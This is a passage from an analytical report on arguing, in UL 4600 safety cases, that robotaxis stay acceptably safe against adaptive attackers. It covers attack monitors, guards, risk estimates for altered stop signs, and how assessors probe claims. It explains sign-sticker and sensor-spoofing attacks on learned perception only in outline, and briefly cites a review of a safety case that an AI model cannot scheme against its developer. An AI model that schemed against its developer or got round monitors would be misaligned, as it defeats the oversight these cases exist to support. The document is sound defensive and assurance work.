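A monitor checks for implausible input while the vehicle is driving. It might flag an image region that has an unusual influence on the detector, or an obstacle that only one sensor detects. To be useful, it has to work quickly and cope with new attacks. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) includes both abilities in its scoring system for defences.

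Xiang and colleagues tested an earlier attack detector, DetectorGuard, on two collections of everyday photographs. It raised false alarms on 1.4% to 5.2% of unaltered images, depending on the collection and the object detector. When a patch could be placed on the object, it could guarantee protection for only 2.4% to 12.0% of objects. At ten images a second, even a 1.4% rate would mean a false alarm about every seven seconds. A vehicle could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but consecutive images look alike, so false alarms probably come in runs.

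Because attacks are rare, even a much better monitor would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches every attack and raises a false alarm on 1 trip in 1,000, and someone attacks 1 trip in a million. Over a million trips, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and detect one attack. These figures are invented, but the developer needs real false alarm and miss rates, measured on driving data. The miss rate should come from adaptive tests.

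### When the attacker wants the vehicle to stop

After an alarm, the vehicle can slow down, rely on its other sensors, pull over or stop where it is. The TIGARS study listed needless stops as a hazard, and if the vehicle stops in response to alarms, a person who can set off the monitor can make it stop at will. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument that the fallback is safe.

To continue the example, suppose one in-lane stop in 20,000 leads to an injury, and ignoring a real attack leads to an injury one time in ten. Stopping for all 1,001 alarms causes an expected 0.05 injuries and ignoring them all causes 0.1, so stopping is better. On a fast road, where one stop in 5,000 might lead to an injury, stopping for every alarm causes an expected 0.2 injuries, which is worse than having no monitor.

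Even on the slow road, an attacker can cancel the monitor's expected benefit. Deliberately triggering 2,000 stops there adds an expected 0.1 injuries, as many as the monitor was supposed to prevent. Fewer stops would do the same harm if they happened at a dangerous spot, such as a level crossing.

The vehicle can reduce this harm by slowing gradually, leaving more space ahead and checking its other sensors before deciding whether to stop. But to pull over, it must find the kerb and any cyclists beside it, perhaps using the sensor under attack. The developer therefore needs to test the fallback during an attack, not just after a simulated sensor failure.

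### Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to design the vehicle so that its safety depends as little as possible on learned components. Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough to supply the missing evidence. They therefore recommend placing simpler components, called guards, around the learned ones to check their behaviour and intervene when necessary. Several different layers provide defence in depth, so that one failure doesn't lead straight to an accident.

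A guard works well when it can check safety without learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that must stay inside a fixed area. Conventional navigation software can detect when the drone is about to leave and turn it back, whatever the AI outputs.

A guard for a car has to know where the pedestrians are, so it must perceive the road itself. If it instead uses the main system's picture of the surroundings, it inherits that system's mistakes. The table shows four of the eight arrangements that Bloomfield and Rushby compare. The last column applies them to an attack that hides a pedestrian from the main perception software.

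| Arrangement | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The guard checks planned actions against the main system's picture | Not assurable | The guard doesn't know about the pedestrian either |
| The guard has its own learned perception | Still not assurable, though diversity may help | The guard helps only if the attack doesn't deceive it too |
| A conventional backup brakes for obstacles | Assurable, but possibly crude and incomplete | The backup may brake late and hard |
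| Diverse learned perception, with a conventional backup behind it | Assurable, with fewer crude interventions | The first layers may avoid the need for hard braking |

The conventional backup could resemble the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Bloomfield and Rushby note that such systems help with rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side collisions at junctions in tests by the American Automobile Association. A more capable backup would need better perception, which usually means learned perception, and that would bring back the original difficulty.

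They propose a compromise based on nuclear power stations, where a middle layer of protection reduces how often the emergency shutdown has to act. In a car, the main system might identify an object as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it, while the backup would detect an obstruction and brake hard. A middle layer with its own perception could change lanes early, avoiding both the collision and the hard braking. They also suggest different backups for different conditions, such as radar in slow traffic and longer-range cameras on motorways.

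The argument is persuasive for accidental failures, but one part of it is weaker against an attacker. The middle layer makes hard braking rare because the situations that defeat it are rare, and an attacker can create those situations on purpose. Even without a neural network, a conventional guard relies on the signal, so carefully verified software will still brake for a false radar echo that looks real. However, engineers can work out which signals would deceive the guard and how hard it would brake, so they can set a firmer limit on the harm.

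Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend changing the service itself where that makes a reliable guard possible, for example by running a shuttle on its own track. A speed limit could serve a similar purpose for a robotaxi. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a taxi could stop from 30 km/h in about 16 metres, compared with 39 metres from 50 km/h. A backup sensor that is dependable only at short range could then be enough to detect obstacles ahead. The vehicle can enforce a fixed speed limit using its wheel sensors, so deceiving its cameras or lidar can't raise the limit.

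## Whether an acceptable-risk argument can hold against an adaptive attacker

Evidence from tests, proofs and backup sensors can show what a vehicle does during an attack, but not how often people will attack it. A developer needs to know both, because ISO 21448 and UL 4600 define risk as a combination of probability and severity. The probability is unusually hard to estimate when an attacker is adaptive, meaning that they study the defence and change the attack to defeat it.

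### Why attacks have no fixed rate

Engineers can measure how quickly brake hoses wear out on one group of vehicles and apply the result to the next. This method is less reliable for deliberate interference with perception, which can become more common after someone posts a video about it.

The rate of attacks depends on publicity. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video encouraging people to stop driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, according to Fortune (2024). An upcoming vote on expanding robotaxi services in the city gave the group a motive it might not have had a year earlier. The rate also depends on the defence. If a developer makes its lidar hard to spoof, some attackers will give up and others may attack road signs instead.

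*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) compares security breaches with ordinary failures. Reliability engineers describe a system's use with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. Littlewood and colleagues argue that security never has a fixed profile, because attackers abandon methods that fail and invent ones that nobody had imagined. They add that after a first breach, many more may follow with little effort, so breaches come in clusters.

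A robotaxi fleet makes such clusters more likely. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, published with the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Editorial to the 2024 Winter Issue* (2024), notes that when every vehicle has the same computer driver, the whole fleet can learn from one mistake, but one flaw can also cause failures across the fleet. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). Nobody had attacked those vehicles, but someone who finds a flaw of that kind can use it against any vehicle in the fleet.

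### What people have done to driverless vehicles

Most documented interference on public roads is vandalism. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set a Waymo on fire in February 2024, and in June police arrested a man accused of slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos over three nights, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Time reports that people who attacked Waymos during protests in Los Angeles may have been trying to block traffic or objecting to cameras whose footage the police can use. Vandalism can also endanger passengers. The AI Incident Database lists a 2026 newspaper report of a rider trapped inside a Waymo in San Francisco while vandals smashed it.

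Other people have obstructed the vehicles without damaging them. A prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto one San Francisco street, which misused the booking service but did not interfere with the sensors (Fortune, 2026). In Denver, a man has stopped Waymos with his car, trapped them behind traffic cones and thrown eggs at them, in about 30 incidents since the service began in September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). His car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, but his motive is unknown (Police1, *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times*, 2026). The incidents cost Waymo about $2,000, and prosecutors declined to bring charges because they saw no damage (Tangermann, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, 2026).

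The cones are close to the boundary between obstruction and perception interference. A Waymo behind a cone perceives it correctly and treats the space beyond it as closed, so nobody has deceived its sensors. But a cone that covers a camera hides part of the scene. Tangermann mentions both explanations for why the tactic works.

None of these reports describes anyone aiming a laser at a lidar or altering a sign to deceive a driverless vehicle. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an infrared beam leaves no mark and an operator might record the result as an unexplained stop. The Denver incidents are informative mainly about attackers, showing that one person with cheap equipment will repeat a method that works and that the law may not stop him quickly.

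### What an attack adds to the total risk

UL 4600 highly recommends adding all the risks into one total, and *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains why. A vehicle on public roads can meet so many different rare events that together they are too likely to ignore. If 500 hazards each cause 0.1 injuries a year, a developer who judges them one at a time may dismiss them all and miss 50 injuries a year.

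Because UL includes foreseeable abuse and physical attacks in the standard's scope, they belong in the total. The entry for one kind of attack is the product of four numbers:

expected injuries a year = attacks a year × vehicles exposed to each attack × share of vehicles deceived × injuries per deceived vehicle.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet of robotaxis drives 50 million miles a year and injures 50 people in ordinary traffic. The developer's limit is 60 injuries a year. Someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and 600 taxis pass it before the road authority cleans it three days later. The stickers make 5% of those taxis drive through without stopping, and 1 in 100 of the taxis that fail to stop injures someone.

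| | One junction | Copied at 40 junctions | Copied with better stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered junctions a year | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Taxis passing each one | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Share that fail to stop | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Injuries per failure to stop | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Injuries a year from the attack | 0.3 | 12 | 120 |
| Injuries a year in total | 50.3 | 62 | 170 |

With one altered junction, the fleet's average rises from 1 injury per million miles to 1.006, a change too small to measure. At that junction, there is a 26% chance that a taxi injures someone within three days. If a taxi normally injures someone there on 1 pass in 5 million, the stickers have made each pass 2,500 times more dangerous. The people who live beside the junction bear almost all of this risk, which the average per mile does not show.

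The total stays within the limit for up to 33 altered junctions a year. If a video of the first attack leads people to copy it at 40 junctions in a year, the fleet exceeds the limit, even though the vehicles, the software and every test result have not changed. If the imitators also improve the stickers, the attack causes more injuries than all other causes combined.

Adding expected injuries gives the right expected total even when the attacks have a common cause, but it doesn't show how much injuries could vary from year to year. A 1% chance of 1,200 injuries in a year and a certainty of 12 both count as 12 expected injuries. A developer who expects attacks to spread by imitation should therefore report estimated injuries for a bad year as well as the average.

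### Estimating the frequency anyway

If the developer leaves the number of attacks blank, it counts as zero in the total, which is almost certainly wrong, so a rough estimate is better. Littlewood and colleagues defend such estimates. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief given what that person knows, and consider this no less scientific than counting frequencies. They also observe that a newly invented attack looks to the system's owner much like a freak natural event, since both are inputs that nobody had thought of. Engineers who can assign a probability to such an event can try to do the same for an attack.

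Incident records can narrow the estimate. Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Stumpf. If nobody had deceived one with an altered sign in that distance, the 3/*n* rule would put the rate of such attacks below about one per 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. The expected number of attacks on the invented fleet would then be at most about one every two years, far fewer than 33 a year.

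The rule works only if next year's attackers behave like last year's and any past attack would have been noticed. The man in Denver produced about 30 incidents in roughly three months. One equally persistent person with stickers could use up nearly the whole allowance of 33 before the developer revised its estimate.

Someone who favours estimates can answer that the developer only needs to know whether the number of attacks a year is likely to be above or below 33, and can revise its view as reports arrive. That works if the experts' range lies well to one side of 33. If their range is 1 to 200, the estimate can't support the claim, and picking a number in the middle would only hide the uncertainty.

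### Assuming that the attack happens

The developer can instead leave out the frequency of attacks and limit the harm from each one. Littlewood and colleagues explain that nuclear engineers may similarly express the reliability of a reactor's protection system as the probability that it fails when needed, because the number of emergencies shouldn't affect how the system is judged. They consider it more natural to describe security in the same way, as the ability to resist an attack of a given size.

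For the altered junction, the claim might be that a taxi injures someone on at most 1 pass in 2,000 when the attacker uses published sticker patterns. Testers can check the parts of that claim, and it stays true no matter how many people copy the attack.

The conditional claim doesn't give the risk to someone who crosses the road there, because that also depends on how many junctions are altered. At the same figure of 1 in 2,000, one altered junction leads to 0.3 injuries a year, and 400 lead to 120. The claim also covers only the stated class of attack, so it no longer applies if an attacker designs better stickers.

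Both problems become smaller if the developer assumes that every attack works and focuses on reducing the resulting harm. If every taxi that passed an altered sign failed to stop, each altered junction would cause 6 injuries, and the fleet could tolerate only one altered junction a year. If the taxis instead approached every junction slowly enough to give way to crossing traffic, and this cut the harm to 1 injury per 100,000 failures to stop, the fleet could tolerate about 1,600 altered junctions a year, whatever the stickers looked like. The frequency of attacks still matters in principle, but the developer no longer has to predict it closely. However, trips would be slower for everyone, and the developer would need evidence for the new harm figure.

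### Outcomes that no average can offset

Koopman and Widen think that adding up risk is not enough, with or without an attacker. Under the new definitions they propose, a system is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints, which are limits that stakeholders place on risk or other aspects of the system. Low total risk would usually be one of these constraints, but meeting it couldn't compensate for breaking another.

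Their definition of risk combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with the importance that stakeholders attach to the consequences. Some consequences may be decisive no matter how unlikely they are. A pattern can consist of losses that occur together or losses that continue because nobody acted on an emerging trend. A loss counts regardless of who is to blame, so a developer couldn't remove an injury from the record on the grounds that an attacker caused it.

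In one of their hypothetical cases, total road deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths double. Some people would reject that outcome even though fewer people had died. Similarly, residents might reject a fleet whose average injury rate had hardly changed while one junction became 2,500 times more dangerous. A limit of 1 injury per 100,000 passes at any single junction would rule out such a fleet, since the altered junction has 1 per 2,000.

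Constraints that are too strict would make driverless vehicles impossible. Nobody can guarantee that an attacker will never cause a death, so a rule requiring that guarantee would keep out even vehicles that saved many lives. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints may reduce the overall benefit. However, a constraint can limit a risk without requiring it to be zero, and it can apply to the vehicle's behaviour, which the developer controls. For example, Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi might avoid a road where an earlier one has got stuck. A similar rule could keep robotaxis away from a junction after one has driven through a stop sign there.

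Stakeholders set the constraints according to the definitions, but the developer writes the safety case under UL 4600, and people who live beside a junction don't usually take part.

### Measuring resistance by the attacker's effort

Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring a system's security by the effort attackers spend before a breach, rather than by the time that passes. Time is a poor measure because even a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Effort includes the attacker's money, time, experience and ability, as well as practice on a different copy of the system.

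If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's resistance is

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

the probability that it survives an attack of effort *e*. In the simplest version, the chance of success is the same for every hour of effort, and *R*(*e*) = exp(−*e*/*m*), where *m* is the average effort to a breach. With an invented average of 1,000 hours, a vehicle has about a 90% chance of surviving one attacker who spends 100 hours. If 40 people each spend 100 hours independently, the chance falls to about 2%.

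The simple version may be wrong in either direction. Attackers are likely to try their best ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall over time, but they also learn from failures, which should raise it. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that the two effects might cancel out, but leave this for experiments to settle. The 40 attackers also may not be independent. They achieve little more than one person would if they all try the same ideas, but may do much better if they share what they learn. Littlewood and colleagues treat even a failed attempt as having value, since an attacker can sell a list of passwords that don't work.

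Measuring an attacker's effort was a research problem from the start. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reports a pilot experiment to collect data on breaches, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on the difficulties of measuring effort and reward. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, effort is likely to be a complex variable that covers education, skill and experience, so an hour of a laser engineer's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a teenager's.

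For a robotaxi fleet, the more serious objection is that the measure covers only the first successful attack. Like a feasibility rating, it goes out of date once someone publishes a working sticker pattern, because later attackers can copy the pattern. A developer who cited the 1,000 hours in a safety case would then be overstating the effort those attackers need.

The measure can still help if the developer reports two figures, the effort needed to find an attack and the effort needed to repeat it. The second matters more for the total risk, and the developer can raise it. For example, if software updates make an old pattern useless within a week, imitators have to redo some of the design work. Effort can also be used to compare two designs fairly if the same team has attacked both. Effort doesn't replace the frequency, because converting it into injuries a year requires knowing how much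 effort people will spend, and Littlewood and colleagues concede that this is hard to find out.

### Parity with human drivers

People can interfere with human drivers too, by removing a stop sign, shining a bright light through a windscreen or dropping a stone from a bridge, and society still allows human driving. On this view, a driverless vehicle needs only to be at least as safe overall as a human driver, counting the harm from attackers. Suppose human drivers would injure 80 people over the invented fleet's 50 million miles, while the taxis injure 62 even with 40 altered junctions. Banning the taxis because of the attack would mean 18 more injuries a year, which is hard to justify to the people injured.

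The public may not accept this. Koopman (2025) hypothesizes that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. Almost any driver would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it. The Safety-Critical Systems Club paper adds that courts decide guilt on the facts of each case and don't excuse negligence because of lives saved elsewhere.

The figure of 80 is also harder to obtain than it looks. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* explains that a fair comparison has to allow for differences in roads, weather, traffic, drivers and vehicle equipment. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club paper reports. A developer who compares taxis on quiet streets with drivers on all roads could calculate a large safety margin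 that doesn't exist, and then use it to offset the harm from attacks.

Defenders of parity can fairly reply that public opinion and legal fault don't measure harm, and that better data can fix the baseline. But the comparison depends on the attacks staying limited. With better stickers at 40 junctions, the taxis injure 170 people, more than twice as many as human drivers would. The average driver's record doesn't worsen in this way, because no single pattern of stickers deceives most drivers. Parity is therefore a sensible minimum, but meeting it today gives little assurance against an attack that works only on machines.

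### A claim that survives imitation

An acceptable-risk argument can hold against an adaptive attacker if the risk stays acceptable even when attacks become common. Of the four factors, the number of vehicles exposed to each attack is often the easiest for the developer to control.

Suppose each taxi compares what it detects at a junction with what earlier taxis detected there, and when a stop sign appears to be missing, staff close the junction to the fleet within two hours. About 17 taxis pass through before the closure, instead of 600. The chance of an injury at the junction falls from 26% to just under 1%, and the fleet can tolerate about 1,200 altered junctions a year instead of 33. Even with the better stickers, it can tolerate 120 instead of 3. The developer can state these numbers in the safety case, with evidence that the taxis detect missing signs and staff respond in time.

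The attacker can also adapt to street closures. A person who wants robotaxis off a street now only needs to make its stop sign unreadable, and the developer will withdraw service there. This attack injures fewer people, but the safety case must still count the closed streets as a loss, because Koopman and Widen's definition of loss includes harm to society as well as injury. The developer has to show that the loss of service is acceptable too, including for passengers who were relying on a taxi to reach them.

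## How assessors judge the argument

A developer that claims its fleet could tolerate 1,200 altered junctions a year still has to convince someone who did not write the safety case. Conformance with UL 4600 depends on both a self-assessment and an independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*.

### The two assessments under UL 4600

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case in the self-assessment. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. UL similarly said that assessments under the first edition emphasise whether a safety case is "reasonably complete and well formed". These details may have changed since the FAQ was last updated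 in 2021. The 2022 edition revised the rules on assessment, including the distinction between external and independent assessors, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*.

Under UL 4600, the independent assessor judges the safety case and does not need to attack the vehicle. An assessor who doubts a claim about stickers can ask for better evidence, but the developer has to produce it. Other schemes give the assessor more to do. In *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020), the assessor tests the vehicle and then advises the authority, which decides whether to allow the vehicle on the road.

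The assessor may work for the developer, although Koopman told Mobility Engineering that he encourages companies to use an outside firm such as TÜV or Lloyd's Register. British guidance defines independence more strictly. The *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors* from the IET, a professional body for engineers, describes a judgement separate from everyone who designs, develops or operates the system. An employee in another department could meet that description and still want the launch to go ahead. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) adds a useful protection by letting the client comment on the assessor's report but not veto it or require changes.

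A developer that passes an assessment receives no certificate and can keep the assessment private. Koopman said that the only people who know about the sign-off are "the people in the room". UL Standards & Engagement also accepts that companies may use UL 4600 as guidance, and mentions that Waymo and the truck developer Aurora refer to it in their safety documents. Such a reference doesn't show that anyone has assessed the company's safety case.

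Outsiders can practise assessing only the safety cases and related material that developers publish. Uber published its safety case framework in 2019, and Taguchi and Ishikawa (2021) used it for a trial evaluation in *Experimental Conformance Evaluation on UBER ATG Safety Case Framework with ANSI/UL 4600*. With a framework but no test records, readers can check the structure of an argument, but not how a particular car responds to an altered sign.

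### Examining the claim about an altered stop sign

In the earlier stop sign argument, a taxi stops if either its map or its camera shows a stop sign, and the developer concludes that the risk from altered signs is acceptable. An assessor could ask six questions about that claim. The answers in the table are invented.

| Question | Inadequate answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hazard listed? | The hazard log lists misread signs, with fog and dirt as the causes | The log lists a failure to stop because someone altered the sign, and links it to a claim |
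| Is the attacker stated? | "Vandals" | A person on public property who owns a similar vehicle, looks for newly installed signs and has a month to prepare |
| Are the exclusions argued? | The developer excludes stolen signs because stealing them is a crime | The developer excludes stolen signs because human drivers can't see them either, and shows that taxis still give way at such junctions |
| Does the evidence match the software and the attack? | 300 passes with last year's software and stickers copied from research papers | 300 passes with the software now in service and stickers designed against it |
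| What would prove the claim false? | A serious accident | The map lacks more than 1 in 200 of the signs that people alter, or taxis that miss a sign fail to give way more than 2% of the time |
| Who has tried to prove it false? | The perception team reviewed its own design | An outside team spent six weeks trying, and its report lists every attempt |

The assessor checks the hazard by following the link from the log to the claim and from the claim to the test records. The assessor should also trace a few test records back to the claims, because a test that supports no claim often means that somebody changed the argument without updating the rest. If the log lists only natural causes for a misread sign, the linked tests will probably cover only fog and dirt.

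The description of the attacker determines which tests are relevant. If the developer writes that the attacker owns a similar vehicle, stickers copied from research papers are not a fair test, because this attacker can design better ones. The word "vandals" doesn't specify what the attackers can do, so almost any test would seem to match it.

UL 4600 requires an argument for each exclusion. Pointing out that stealing signs is illegal isn't enough, because the assessor still doesn't know what an autonomous taxi will do at a junction where someone has stolen one. An adequate argument covers that behavior, and the assessor can ask for the test that supports it.

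Checking the software version is simple but easy to neglect. The assessor chooses a test run and compares the version number in its recording with the version on the road. If they differ, the developer has to show that the changes could not have affected how the taxi reads signs. That is hard to show for a retrained neural network, which can stop recognising particular images while its average accuracy improves.

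A serious accident is a poor test of the claim because it comes too late, and taxis could drive past hundreds of altered signs before hitting anybody. The figures in the adequate answer come from the argument itself. If the camera misreads every altered sign, they only just meet the developer's limit of 1 failure per 100,000 approaches. If the map has more gaps or the taxis give way less reliably than the argument assumes, the claim is false unless something else improves. The assessor can also use the 3/*n* rule to work out that supporting the 2% figure takes about 150 independent encounters with crossing traffic without a failure.

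When assessors ask who has tried to break the claim, they learn as much from the failed attempts as from the successful ones. Six weeks spent on one sticker design tests the claim less than six weeks spent looking for unmapped signs. If nobody has tried, the assessor should record that, because readers may otherwise take the lack of known failures as a good test result.

A safety case with all six inadequate answers would still leave nothing blank. It could pass an audit of completeness and traceability, because the log has an entry, the attacker is named and the links lead to real test records. Deciding that copied stickers are the wrong test takes technical judgement. Under UL 4600, most of that judgement comes from the self-assessment, so the people best placed to object work for the developer. An independent assessor can go further than an audit, and probably should for deliberate interference.

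### How closely to look

The ISA Working Group advises assessors to match their effort to the risk, but warns them not to use the risk claimed in the safety case. A serious mistake in the case may be the reason the claimed risk is low. The assessor should instead consider how likely the case is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst.

In the stop sign argument, for example, the headline figure was 0.6 failures per 100,000 approaches, which might lead an assessor to skim. The same argument gives 120 failures per 100,000 approaches at a junction missing from the map. An assessor who started from the worst outcome would spend most of the available time examining the map.

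According to the guidance, errors are more likely when the technology is new or the authors are inexperienced, but long experience can also lead to errors by making authors complacent. A robotaxi developer could be both complacent and inexperienced if it has years of practice in arguing about ordinary traffic but almost none in arguing about attackers.

### Defeaters and residual doubt

An assessor who finds a weakness in the argument needs a way to decide how much it matters. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of defeater in Goal Structuring Notation. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument that shows the claim is wrong and has its own support, such as a recording of a taxi driving past an altered sign. An undercutting defeater is a further fact that removes a reason to believe the claim, although the claim may still be true. For example, the assessor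 might discover that the testers used stickers designed for another company's camera.

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method is built around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Authors and reviewers deliberately search for defeaters and record each one with its answer. They should accept the top claim only when they can think of no remaining doubt that would change the decision. Under Assurance 2.0, evidence should also distinguish a true claim from a false one. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false.

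Suppose the claim is that the camera resists stickers even from someone who has studied the vehicle. The probabilities here are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Belief in the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clean passes with copied stickers | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Outside team fails to defeat the camera in six weeks | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |

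The 300 passes hardly change the assessor's belief, because a camera with a serious weakness would probably have passed too. The probabilities are judgements, and another assessor might choose different ones. But having to write down how likely a vulnerable vehicle is to pass makes people ask whether the test would expose the weakness.

Some doubts will remain after this work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns a safety case that an AI model cannot scheme against its developer, but its advice to reviewers also applies here. Any remaining defeater should be a residual doubt whose risk somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted. Google DeepMind described the defeaters it had identified as important but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the residual risk while a defeater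 remains unmitigated.

They also suggest that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's opinion. In the stop sign example, an assessor who first reads a long defence of the camera tests may never think about the map.

### Confidence arguments and Waymo's credibility check

Loba and colleagues would include the reasons for trust in the safety case itself. The developer marks important steps of the risk argument with "assurance claim points" and attaches a separate confidence argument to each. For example, to support the claim that the map contains nearly all the stop signs, the developer would explain who surveyed the streets, when, and why they are unlikely to have missed new signs. A further branch, the soundness argument, covers the methods used to find weaknesses in the whole case, such as independent reviews and defeaters.

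This saves an assessor from guessing why the developer trusted a piece of evidence. However, Loba and colleagues call an argument sound if experts in the field judge that its authors have dealt sufficiently with the remaining uncertainty. The experts' judgment about an altered sign may depend on whether any of them has ever tried to fool a camera.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) introduced Waymo's own method, the Case Credibility Assessment. The method examines the credibility of the argument from the top down and the credibility of the evidence from the bottom up, and it also checks implementation. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail. For the argument, reviewers ask whether the acceptance criteria are justified and whether the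 chosen measurements and targets suit them. For the evidence, they ask whether each test method is technically sound and well managed, and whether its results are representative and cover enough. Waymo repeats the process as arguments and evidence change.

For the stop sign, a reviewer would use the top-down part to question a limit that averages over all altered signs when the danger is concentrated at unmapped ones, and the bottom-up part to question tests that cover only published stickers. Both are good questions, but the reviewer has to think of them, and the method as Ullrich and colleagues describe it has no step that supplies an attacker's point of view. Favarò and colleagues present their paper as an account of methods rather than results, so outsiders can't see whether any of Waymo's claims has failed the check.

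### How well reviewers find flaws

All these methods rely on reviewers noticing what is wrong. Yu and colleagues describe a four-stage review that Tim Kelly proposed and the Goal Structuring Notation standard now uses. Reviewers work out what the argument is, check its form, check that it is stated fully enough to judge, and only then criticise it.

Many reviewers may never get as far as criticising the argument. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Kelly compared finding the argument in such material to industrial archaeology, and warned that tired reviewers resort to commenting on the presentation. Authors make this worse when they assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

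Few controlled trials have counted how many known flaws human reviewers find, so nobody can give a reliable detection rate for a UL 4600 assessment. A developer could get a rough figure for its own case by using two reviewers who don't confer. Suppose the first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including 4 of the first reviewer's 12. This suggests that the second reviewer finds about a third of all the flaws in the case, so the total is about 30, of which the two have found 18. The method assumes that reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two safety engineers with the same training would probably overlook the same attacks, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate.

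Yu and colleagues recently tested how well language models review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They then scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they sometimes hallucinated, and some of their comments were too generic to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary.

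Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so those failings may now be less common. The choice of scores is a more lasting limitation, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss the one flaw that matters. None of the three scores measures the share of flaws a model finds.

Researchers have also used language models to write defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters from an earlier study by Viger and colleagues. They concern two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control (317 elements) and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN (506 elements). Human reviewers scored each component of a defeater 0 if it was absent or broke the rules, 1 if it was present but generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

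That scale would be useful for perception interference. "Someone might attack the camera" would probably score 1, since it applies to every driverless vehicle and the developer would already know it. "Someone might alter a stop sign installed since the last map update" should score 2. A model that produced many defeaters like the second would help an assessor with little security experience, though someone would still have to check whether each one was true.

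### The objection that safety cases seek confirmation

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that when people have to show that a system is safe, they look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers try to find out how the system could cause harm.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance plane. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the plane's safety case should have revealed the danger but didn't. It also criticised the company acting as independent adviser for supporting the work without checking it properly. Many of those involved had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it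 had flown for decades. A robotaxi developer with millions of miles driven and no recorded sensor attack could easily make the same assumption.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod safety case was a bad one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the danger. Defenders can also reply that authors who use defeaters have a formal duty to look for reasons to doubt their argument. But an author under pressure can list and answer ten weak defeaters and leave out the strong one.

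Favarò and colleagues acknowledge Leveson's concern. They say that Waymo designed its approach to minimise confirmation bias, and they hope that publishing it will counter the belief that safety cases include only good news. Publishing the method lets outsiders criticise it, but they would need the results to tell whether Waymo left out an unfavourable test.

The objection is especially serious for deliberate interference because evidence that a system resists it is easy to collect. In the tests on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design failed to hide the sign. A developer who wanted reassurance could find plenty of stickers that don't work, test them honestly and report a perfect record. The most practical protection is to give some people the task of making the system fail, with the time and equipment to do it, and to reward them for each failure they cause.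 Their report goes into the safety case even if the developer dislikes it.

### Whether safety assessors know enough about attacks

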